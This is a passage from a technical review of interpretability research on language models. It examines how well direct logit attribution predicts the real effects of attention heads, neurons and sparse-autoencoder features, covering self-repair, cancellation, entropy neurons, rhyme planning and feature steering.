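The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of planning, but Jacopin withdrew part of the claim in a July 2026 revision. Claude's plan was at the newline between the lines, whereas in these two models the intervention worked at the final token of the prompt, and further experiments showed that it has no effect at the newline.

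A direct effect would produce the same spike without any plan. Jacopin chose features whose decoder directions were closest to the vectors of particular words. Injecting such a feature at the final token adds directly to that word's logit, which injecting it at an earlier token can't do. With a larger dictionary, the strongest result came from a feature for "black" in layer 25, which raised that word to 52.2%. Layer 25 is the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, so the injected feature could only affect the output directly.

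Even so, a high direct score wasn't enough to change the output reliably. In earlier attempts, Jacopin picked the features with the largest dot product with a target word and injected them without suppressing the original rhyme. The target never became the top prediction. The model's original prediction led by about 25 logits, far more than these features could make up without ruining the text.

### Which heads carry the plan

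Jacopin also looked for attention heads that connect the rhyme to the output. During the intervention on Gemma, attention to the position he was studying fell from 0.316 to 0.270 in head 5 of layer 21 and rose from 0.107 to 0.134 in head 6 of layer 20. He concluded that these heads carry the decision to the output. In Llama, a different head changed most on each prompt.

This is weak evidence. The Gemma figures come from one prompt for each dictionary, and a change in attention doesn't show that the head affects the chosen word. If the decision takes effect only at the final token, it is already at the position where the model makes its prediction, so no head needs to carry it there.

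Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested heads more directly. They averaged activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token at the end of the first line. In 23 open models, this changed the rhyme of the second line and often the wording before it. When steered towards "-ight", Gemma2 9B replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light".

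For Gemma2 9B, the team steered at the newline and examined a point in the second line where the steered and unsteered versions diverge. They then removed the steering but gave two attention heads, L30H3 and L31H15, their outputs from the steered run. On four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the logit difference between the two continuations. In one case, steering moved the difference from −2.6 to 5.48, and patching the two heads moved it to 4.61.

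The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they contribute significantly to the prediction only at certain words, usually near the end of that second line. MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the rhyme into particular words. Direct logit attribution at that point would assign much of the prediction to these MLPs and none to the state at the newline, although changing that state changes the line that follows.

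Maar and colleagues' results also help explain why Jacopin found nothing at the newline. All their models responded to steering on the last word of the first line, but only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded strongly at the newline. Other models may keep the rhyme information at that last word.

The studies disagree more about whether the plan shapes the words before the rhyme. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what was left. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had been leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen steered rhyme features in Qwen3 and found that the steered lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the unsteered ones. Steering did change the rhyme in the largest models, up to about 40% of the time, so these models stored information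 about the rhyme early but made little use of it in choosing the words before it.

### Why training produces features with no immediate use

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why training a language model to predict the next token also produces features that don't help with that prediction. The paper calls a feature useless for the next token if a perfect predictor of that token would not need it.

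Training adjusts the model's parameters along the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the prediction error changes fastest. The loss adds up errors at every position. For the activation at a chosen layer and position, Rofin and colleagues split the gradient into three parts:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

- **Direct learning** comes from the error on the next token, through paths that pass through this activation.
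- **Pre-caching** comes from errors on later tokens, because later positions can attend to this one.
- **Circuit sharing** comes from paths that avoid this activation altogether. The model uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation that is useful somewhere else also runs here.

"Direct" has a broader meaning here than in DLA. Direct learning includes paths through later layers at the same position, so it can produce a feature whose DLA score is zero, such as one that acts on the answer through a single later MLP.

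To classify a feature by origin, the researchers train a model and find the feature's direction $w$ in the finished network. They then repeat the training run with the same data in the same order. At each step, they measure how far the activation along $w$ still is from its final value:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot r_{\theta} - w \cdot r_{\theta^*}\right)^2$$

Here $r_\theta$ is the model's residual stream during training and $r_{\theta^*}$ is its residual stream after training. They add up how much each part of the gradient reduces this gap over the whole run to find which of the three parts contributed most to the feature.

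One of their toy tasks requires pre-caching. The model reads random tokens and then has to output the tokens that most often came after "A". Information that the previous token was "A" doesn't help predict the next random token, but the model needs it at later positions. When the researchers blocked gradients from later positions, small two-layer transformers failed to learn the task.

They also trained a transformer on the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the contribution of each part of the gradient to the model's representation of a square.

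| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares with no effect on the next move, direct learning makes no clear contribution, but the other two do. The model still represents these squares, though less accurately than other squares.

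States with very different roles can therefore have near-zero direct scores at a given position. Pre-caching can produce a state that does nothing for the next token but determines a later one, like the rhyme at the newline. Circuit sharing can produce a state that nothing uses from that position, because the model learned the computation for use at another position. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change the state where it first appears and check the later tokens as well as the next one.

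Rofin and colleagues did this for SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. They set a feature to zero at position $i$ and measured the change $d_j$ in the model's predicted probabilities for each later token $j$ (the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). They then compared the effect on later tokens with the effect on the next one:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

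A high $Q$ means the feature matters mostly for later tokens. Features for code and other formal text were more common at both extremes. Because $Q$ is a ratio, a feature with very small effects can still have a high value.

A high $Q$ also does not mean that the feature represents a planned word. Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the residual stream, and the maps relied less on high-$Q$ features than on low-$Q$ ones. Features that help predict the next token often help predict later ones too, because neighbouring tokens depend on similar information. Being able to read a future word from an activation is therefore poor evidence that the model stored it there for later use.

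## Components whose removal changes little, and neurons that act through normalisation

In Qwen3-8B, Gong and colleagues patched the attention head with the largest direct score for starting a tool call, and the call logit hardly changed. This can happen because later components compensate for the change, or because they cancel much of the head's output even in a normal run. Conversely, a neuron with almost no direct score can change the output through the final normalisation. The experiments that established these effects used whole layers, attention heads and single neurons, not dictionary features.

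### Later layers that compensate

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared direct scores with ablation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For every attention and MLP layer, they computed the direct score for the model's top-ranked token, then measured how much that token's logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt.

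On most prompts and in most layers, removing a layer lowered the output token's logit by less than the layer's direct score. The drop should have been at least as large as the score, since removal can also disrupt the layers that depend on the removed one. The drop and the direct score were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recomputed every layer's direct score after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more, and the late MLPs, which normally push the top token's logit down, pushed it down less. When they ablated middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a middle layer with a direct score of 1 would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

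The balance between the responses changed with depth. At layer 23 of 32, the ablated layer's direct score accounted for 92% of the variation in the response, and almost all of that response came from MLPs lowering the token's logit less than they had before the ablation.

The 2022 study of indirect objects in GPT-2 small had already found backup heads that became active when the usual ones were missing. It suggested dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, as a possible cause. But the Chinchilla model also compensated for missing components and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

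### Removing a single head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's own direct score:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DLA}_{\text{head}}$$

In their hypothetical example, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 logits lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

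Later components could produce those numbers in two quite different ways:

| Case | Head | Later components | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, normal run | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Cancellation, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup, normal run | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.2 in both cases, but the direct score means something different in each. With cancellation, the head's net contribution was never more than 0.2 logits. With a backup, the head did contribute the full 0.5 logits in the normal run, and the ablation shows only that other components can partly compensate for its removal.

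Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on a million tokens in Pythia-1B and found it in other model families too, mostly in later layers. Self-repair was incomplete on average and very noisy. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and larger than the original direct effect on another, where removing the head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair came from the final normalisation. Suppose the scale is $s$ in the normal run and $s'$ after the ablation. If nothing else responds, the change in the token's logit $z$ is

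$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right) z + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta\text{DLA}_{\text{head}}$$

A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which scales up the remaining contributions to the logits. Suppose the token's logit is 10, the head's direct score is 0.5, and the divisor falls from $s$ to $s'$, with $s/s' = 1.02$. The rescaling adds 0.2 to the logit and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.31, even though no attention head or MLP has compensated for the removal.

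How often the scale falls depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the scale fell in 91% of cases when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they set it to zero.

The paper estimates that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. It caps each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get this figure, and treats the result more as a sign that the mechanism exists than as a precise measurement. It also gives 30% as a possible share of the self-repair itself, which is a different quantity.

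A few neurons in the last MLP provided another part of the compensation. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most had, usually, a negative direct score in the normal run and a less negative one after the head was removed, as in the cancellation rows of the table. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different prompts involved different neurons, and many other neurons made small changes that largely offset each other.

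Rushing and Nanda also suggest why a model might have backups. If each layer corrects the errors that remain in the residual stream, a signal that a task still needs doing will persist until some component does it. Removing the component that usually does the task leaves the signal in place for a later one to act on. In partial support, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as if the task were already complete. They also give evidence against the idea, including that induction heads don't seem to have backups.

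To check for self-repair, a researcher can compute the direct score of every later component in the normal run and after the ablation. If those scores change enough to offset the ablated component's lost contribution, a small total effect doesn't mean that the component did nothing. Holding the later components and the normalisation scale at their normal values should make the full effect of the ablation reappear, and releasing them one at a time shows which ones compensate. Rushing and Nanda also recommend avoiding zero ablation, because it changes the length of the residual stream most.

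### Does the model respond to damage?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components were already opposing the removed signal, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. The word "repair" suggests instead that components switch on when something is missing.

They asked four instruction-tuned models whether factual statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. They varied the core in steps instead of deleting it. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves a core neuron at its normal value, −1 gives it its value from the other statement in the pair, and 0 sets it halfway between the two.

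At each dose, they measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later neuron or other direction $r$ to the correct answer. A component that switched on only after a loss would stay level and then rise. Within the normal range of doses, the contributions instead followed a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the direction's contribution without the core's signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how much the direction responds to that signal. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, which pushes against whichever answer the core favours. One such neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the correct answer in the normal run and up to +3.9 as the team weakened and reversed the core.

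Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues point out that another smooth curve might fit the same points.

On this view, an ordinary ablation applies a dose whose size the experimenter doesn't choose. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4 and one unit of dose is a change of 2 in activation, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. Swapping in the false statement's activation would give a dose of only −1. For a pair with activations of 6 and 5, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −11. These uneven doses may cause part of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

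The main weakness is that the line holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Outside that range the response levels off, so the equation doesn't directly describe many zero ablations. The experiments also cover a single task with a one-token answer, and Ahmad and colleagues chose most directions because the tokens decoded from them concerned truth or falsity. In GPT-2 Small's indirect object identification circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

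Ahmad and colleagues also disagree with Rushing and Nanda about normalisation, finding that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. The two figures could both be right because the experiments differ. Swapping a neuron's value for one from a similar prompt doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting a head often does. Ahmad and colleagues also measured the difference between two answers' logits instead of one token's logit, and a change of scale affects the difference between two large logits less than it affects either logit.

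When testing whether a state drives an action, it helps to vary the state's strength in steps as well as ablate it. The graded changes show whether a later component already opposes the state in normal use. A single ablation can't distinguish that opposition from a response to the damage the ablation causes.

### Vectors that later heads erase

Cancellation can also give a large direct score to a component that contributes almost nothing to the prediction. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case in GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers. They tracked the output $b$ of each component through the residual stream $a$ with the ratio

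$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is about 1 while the stream still contains the whole vector and 0 once it is gone. For L0H2, a head in the first layer (layer 0), the ratio stayed near 1 until the attention heads in layer 2 ran and then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of L0H2's output.

To test whether those heads were responding to L0H2, the team subtracted L0H2's output from the information the heads copied, but left it in the residual stream. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91. The heads therefore erase L0H2's output in response to reading it, rather than happening to write in the opposite direction.

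The direct scores of L0H2 and the heads that erase its output were correlated at −0.70 across tokens. On average, those heads cancelled about 61% of the logit difference attributed to L0H2.

Janiak and colleagues exposed the problem using prompts where L0H2 seemed to help, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". L0H2 had a substantial direct score in favour of "bottom" over "top". They then gave the head unrelated text 300 times, while keeping the original pair of tokens for scoring. L0H2's score stayed almost the same, while the scores of four other high-scoring heads collapsed. L0H2's score should have collapsed too if the head had used the sentence to choose between the words.

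Its output therefore lines up with "bottom" whatever the text is about, so the score carries no information about the prompt. This test alone doesn't prove erasure, because a constant contribution to "bottom" could survive to the output and affect the prediction. The falling ratio shows that most of the vector never reaches the end. For a dictionary feature, a researcher should check both by comparing its score on prompts that do and don't call for the action, and by measuring how much of its vector is still in the final stream.

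GELU-4L is a very small model, and the study concerns only one head. But late MLPs in Chinchilla also partly cancel the effects of attention layers, and Rushing and Nanda traced similar erasure to individual neurons. Contributions against the model's own prediction may be widespread. Ahmad and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 18 models by Oskin, in which contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as those supporting it. If this pattern is common, a single positive score is a poor guide to what remains once the other contributions are added.

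### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons have a large effect on the output without favouring any token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer whose output weights are unusually large but barely affect the logits directly. Training penalises large weights, so a model would be unlikely to keep them if they did nothing. The researchers call these neurons "entropy neurons", after the measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

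Stolfo and colleagues ranked directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream by how strongly they affect the logits through the unembedding. The last dozen or so had almost no effect, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along those directions.

Entropy neurons still increase the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a larger scale and every logit difference shrinks. Suppose a text token leads a tool call by 3 logits, which gives the call a probability of 4.7% if those are the only two options. An entropy neuron that doubles the scale reduces the lead to 1.5 logits and raises the probability to 18%. A model that samples its output would then call the tool almost four times as often.

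The direct score misses an entropy neuron's effect because it holds the scale fixed, while the neuron acts by changing the scale. With the scale fixed, the score depends only on the neuron's dot product with each token's unembedding vector. This is close to zero for every token, so the difference between two tokens is also close to zero. In the earlier equation for removing a head, the second term is then close to zero, leaving only the change of scale.

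To measure the missing part, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average. They measured how much this changed the model's prediction error, first with the normalisation scale free to adjust and then with it held fixed. The two changes were about the same for 100 random neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of those six, the effect with a fixed scale was only a small fraction of the total effect. The neurons are in the last layer, so the difference can't come from later attention heads or MLPs.

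One of these neurons responds when the model is copying repeated text. The researchers showed GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens twice, and the model became much more confident the second time. When they capped the neuron's activation at its first-pass average, the entropy of the output in the second pass fell by as much as 70%. The neuron normally reduces the model's confidence, which slightly increases the loss when the prediction is right and limits it when the prediction is wrong. Its activation also dropped when they disabled an induction head. Information that text is repeating can therefore affect the output through the normalisation scale, an effect that direct scores don't include.

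Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, confirmed this mechanism by removing it. They briefly retrained GPT-2 models while replacing each variable scale with a constant. The models' performance fell only slightly, but they became overconfident. Neutralising any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the prediction error in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version with constant scales.

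They also measured the error that a fixed scale introduces into ordinary direct scores. For each attention head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted the head's output from the final stream, normalised the result again and recorded the exact change in the correct token's logit. The ordinary score differed from this change by 49% of the average effect. With constant scales, the error was zero. The 49% is an average over all heads, so a large score isn't necessarily off by half. The error should often be smaller when comparing two tokens with similar logits, because a change of scale affects the difference between the logits in proportion to the size of that difference.

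*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that base models and the chat models made from them have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, so these neurons don't seem to explain why the two differ in confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that when a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, ablating entropy neurons switches the model from one source to the other more often than ablating random neurons does. Rescaling the logits alone can't change which token ranks first, so if the models in that study always output their top token, the neurons must also have some direct effect.

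The check for this route is cheap. A researcher can subtract the component from the final stream and compute the logits twice, once with the old scale and once with the new one. Stolfo and colleagues summarise the comparison as

$$1 - \frac{\text{effect with the scale fixed}}{\text{effect with the scale free}}$$

which is near 1 for a neuron that acts almost entirely through normalisation. The same calculation works for a feature in an earlier layer if the later components keep their normal outputs. For questions about action, the effect to measure is the probability of the action token, because its rank won't change.

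### What is known about dictionary features

There seem to be no published tests of self-repair on SAE or transcoder features. The equations apply to any vector in the residual stream, so a feature's contribution can in principle be cancelled, replaced or hidden in the normalisation scale in the same ways. How often this happens is unknown, so self-repair is only one possible explanation for the null result with Gemma's "Yes" features.

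The choice of dictionary should matter. Little of the vector that L0H2 wrote would remain in the stream after layer 2 of GELU-4L, so features from an SAE trained there would be less exposed to that error than features from layer 0. Transcoders for late MLPs should represent the erasure as features with negative scores. An entropy neuron's contribution could appear as a feature whose promoted tokens look meaningless, and a researcher who discarded such features as uninterpretable would miss that contribution.

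The closest evidence comes from removing several features together. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes ablations of SAE features linked to learning from examples in the prompt. Removing the selected features at the last position reduced accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points across all 12 combinations of task and SAE type. In one case, removing nine features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

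Any compensation in that case was far from complete. Removing the features as a group also prevents them from compensating for each other, which ablating them one at a time does not. But the experiment measures only the total effect. To measure how much later layers compensated, the researchers would have to compare the drop in the answer's logit with the direct scores of the nine features, and check which later scores changed.

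## What direct scores predict across whole feature dictionaries

The studies so far began with a decision and searched for the components behind it. Researchers can also begin with the dictionary, calculating the weights-only direct score for each feature-token pair and then intervening on a sample of features to see how well the scores predict the results.

### How common token-writing features are

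Liu and Deng scored SAE features in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B this way. They counted a feature as predicting output tokens if its highest-scoring tokens formed a coherent group, which meant passing three tests:

1. The top ten tokens have similar spellings, as "http", "HTTP" and "https" do.
2. The model's own vectors for those ten tokens are similar.
3. The scores are concentrated on a few of the top 100 tokens.

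One feature that passed, in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and related words.

None of the three measures has a natural cutoff. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the measure's median in the layer two-thirds of the way through the network, then applied the same values to every other layer. Half of the features in that reference layer therefore pass each test. If the tests were independent, 12.5% would pass all three, and if they always agreed, 50% would.

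Averaged over layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. These shares depend heavily on the choice of cutoff, but moving the cutoffs anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles left the ranking of layers almost unchanged.

In both Gemma models, the share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and rises to over 50% in the last layer. The patterns probably differ because Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama 3.1 uses separate sets. As a result, an early Gemma feature that recognises a word in the text can look as if it predicts that word. When Liu and Deng compared Llama's encoder vectors with its input embeddings instead, the share was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. Many of the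 early Gemma features that pass therefore probably recognise tokens rather than predict them.

The spelling test also excludes some features that matter for actions. A token that opens a tool call has few variants in the vocabulary, so a feature that strongly promotes it, such as F109925 in Qwen3-8B, could fail the test because the other nine tokens on its list are unrelated.

Liu and Deng checked the scores against the model's behaviour by ablating 100 passing features in each layer they tested, each on the prompt where it was most active. They paired each one with a failing feature that had a decoder vector of similar length and was active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, ablating the passing feature changed the logit more. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits for passing features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for failing ones.

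The projection therefore identifies tokens that the feature affects, at least where the feature is most active. But the comparison uses the size of the change and ignores its sign.

### Recognising a word and producing it

The distinction between recognising and predicting a token matters for steering because people usually choose features to steer by looking at the texts that activate them. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed two scores that separate a feature's relation to the input from its effect on the output. Both scores start from $\ell$, the feature's 20 highest-scoring tokens in the weights-only projection.

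The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature, $T$, that also appear in the list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they strongly amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token in $\ell$ that ranks highest in the model's prediction. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$, and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the score is the increase in

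$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

caused by the intervention. The direct score supplies the list of expected tokens, but the rest of the model runs normally, so the output score measures a total effect. It is high when amplifying the feature makes the model output a token that its weights appear to promote.

Arad and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features from Gemma 2, steering the model as it continues the words "She saw a".

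| | Layer 8, feature 9508 | Layer 22, feature 8827 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring tokens | Forms of "primary" | Forms of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Moderate steering | A sentence about a teacher | A coherent sentence about a girl's hair |
| Strong steering | Repeats "school" | Repeats "hair" |

Strongly steering the "primary" feature does change the output, but the model writes "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Later layers seem to use the feature as information about the input. Its direct scores correctly identify the word it represents but not the word it causes the model to write. A feature with a low output score can therefore still affect the output.

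In a sample of 100 features per layer from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Features in between mostly scored low on both. These middle layers are where one might expect to find a feature that represents a situation and acts through later layers.

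Selecting features by output score made steering more effective. Arad and colleagues measured success by how many tokens from $\ell$ appeared in each steered text. The average rose from about 0.5 to 0.6 with all features to 1.1 to 1.4 with only those whose output score was at least 0.9. Removing features at random made no significant difference. Filtering features from the later layers alone raised the average from about 0.8 to the same range, so the improvement doesn't come only from favoring late layers.

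This test favours the output score because the same list of tokens defines both the score and success. AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of steering a model towards a given concept, is a more independent test.

| Method on Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
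| SAE features with output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Writing the concept into the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right compared with the results AxBench reported. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the gain is 1.9-fold at layer 20 but only 1.2-fold at layer 31, so the rest of the improvement must come from other differences in how they steered. Even the best filtered features did about half as well as asking for the concept in the prompt.

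### Ablating features for a single token

Some features activate almost exclusively on one word and its variants, so the expected effect of removing them is unusually clear. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such features in six models. For the causal experiments, they chose features whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's input embedding than to any other token's.

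They ablated each single-token feature wherever it was active and measured the change in its token's logit. For comparison, they ablated control features from the same dictionary that had similar activations. They did this at all 208 layers covered by seven dictionary sets. In 178 of them, ablating single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating the controls.

The average effect was small, though. In Gemma-2-2B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries, a public collection of SAEs, ablation lowered the logit by 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Liu and Deng's changes were much larger, partly because they tested each feature where it was most active, while Cho and colleagues averaged over every position where it was active.

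The choice of token also limits what "necessary" means here. A feature for "apple" is active when the model has just read "apple", and the experiment measures how likely the model is to output "apple" again, which is seldom the correct next token. The result shows that these features support their own token's logit, but removing that support might not cause any more wrong predictions.

Early features had smaller effects on the output but larger effects on later layers. Ablating them caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption to the intermediate predictions, which Cho and colleagues read with the logit lens. Some of that difference is expected because an early feature has more layers after it to disrupt. The result is still consistent with the "primary" example, where a feature with almost no tendency to promote its own word had a visible effect through later layers.

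The results also depend on the dictionary. After each ablation, Cho and colleagues checked how far the token fell in the logit-lens ranking at the same layer. With the Llama Scope dictionaries, the token's rank number no more than doubled for 96% to 98% of features, which suggests that other parts of the residual stream carried much the same information. The figure was 62% to 71% for four of the five Gemma dictionary sets and 91% for the fifth.

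The Llama Scope results come from different base models, so the dictionary can't be the only explanation. Within the Gemma models, however, features for the same token had larger effects on later layers in one family of dictionaries than in another. Changing only the rule that determines which features become active produced a difference in the opposite direction, so Cho and colleagues suspect that other parts of the training procedure are responsible. A feature that seems essential in one dictionary may therefore have a more redundant counterpart in another, so an ablation result from one dictionary may not hold in the other.

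### The same feature in different contexts

A weights-only list gives a feature the same promoted tokens on every prompt. The feature's total effect can be much less consistent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* measures this for SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. On up to 64 prompts where a feature was active, the researchers ran the model from the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature and subtracted the logits:

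$$\Delta^{(c)} = z^{(c)}_{\text{without}} - z^{(c)}_{\text{with}}$$

Each prompt $c$ gives one vector of changes, with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers compared the directions of these vectors across prompts.

If the feature acted only on the output directly, and the final scale didn't change when it was removed, all the vectors would point the same way. Indirect effects can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the direct part has length $a$ and the indirect part has length $b$, and the indirect parts are perpendicular to the direct part and to each other. The cosine similarity between the effects on two prompts is then

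$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

An indirect part twice as long as the direct part reduces the similarity from 1 to 0.2.

The first set of features came from a task about which country a city is in. The researchers expected these features to have relatively stable effects because the facts don't depend on the prompt. The table covers the ones with effects on at least eight prompts.

| Type of SAE | Features | One consistent direction | Effects confined to a few dimensions |
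|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

Nearly all the rest showed no clear pattern. The exact counts depend on how strict the tests are, but features with a single consistent effect were rare in all three dictionaries.

For the other set, the researchers selected 239 features across the three dictionaries from tasks where the model had to copy a word, apply a rule given in the prompt or translate. Their tests assigned a pattern to 80 of these features. The pattern was diffuse for 74 of them, and only three had one consistent direction. This makes sense for a feature that helps with copying, since it has to support "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, and its weights-only list can't give the right token for both. Removing these features together can still make the model fail the task.

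Direct scores may be more reliable for an action token than these figures suggest. The comparison covers the whole vocabulary, so a feature could raise the logit of a tool call on every prompt even if its effects on thousands of other tokens varied. To test this, researchers would have to measure how much the feature changes the action token's logit relative to that of its main alternative on each prompt.

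Duan also measured consistency, but by adding one unit of a feature's decoder direction instead of removing the feature. The stability score is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between the logit change on each prompt and the feature's mean logit change. The table shows this score for features that Duan had predicted would steer cleanly or messily, along with the number of layers that run after the intervention.

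| Model | Layers remaining | Predicted clean | Predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.879 | 0.803 |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 0.610 | 0.538 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.174 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.220 | 0.212 |

Effects were much more consistent in the two models with few layers remaining after the feature. The models also differ in size and type of SAE, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the result fits the idea that later layers account for most of the variation. A weights-only list should be a better guide to a feature near the end of a network than to one in the middle.

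### Predicting side effects from direct scores

Duan tried to predict, before any steering, which features would have unwanted effects. The experiment covered 300 features in each of the four models. One predictor was the overall size of a feature's direct scores across the vocabulary, which Duan calls its direct-logit footprint. Others were based on the feature's activations, how often it was active together with other features, and how close its decoder direction was to those of its neighbours.

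Duan measured side effects by counting how many features in a later SAE changed by more than a set amount. A larger direct-logit footprint correlated with more of these changes in Llama-3.1-8B (rank correlation 0.464) and Pythia-70M (0.391), and was the best single predictor of this kind of side effect in both models. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was the crowding of decoder directions, with a correlation of 0.466.

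Part of the correlation in Llama may come from decoder vector length, which varies considerably in this dictionary. Duan added the same multiple of each decoder vector, so longer vectors meant stronger interventions, and longer vectors also have larger direct scores.

In a stricter test, Duan ranked new features by how clean they were predicted to be and steered them on new text. This time, Duan measured side effects as the number of changed features divided by the size of the effect on the logits. When the ranking used only direct-score statistics, the features predicted to be clean in Pythia-70M were more stable (0.864 compared with 0.807) but had no fewer side effects by this measure. In Llama, ranking by direct scores alone made no significant difference to stability or side effects. When the ranking used all the predictors except activation strength, side effects in Llama fell from 0.281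 to 0.209.

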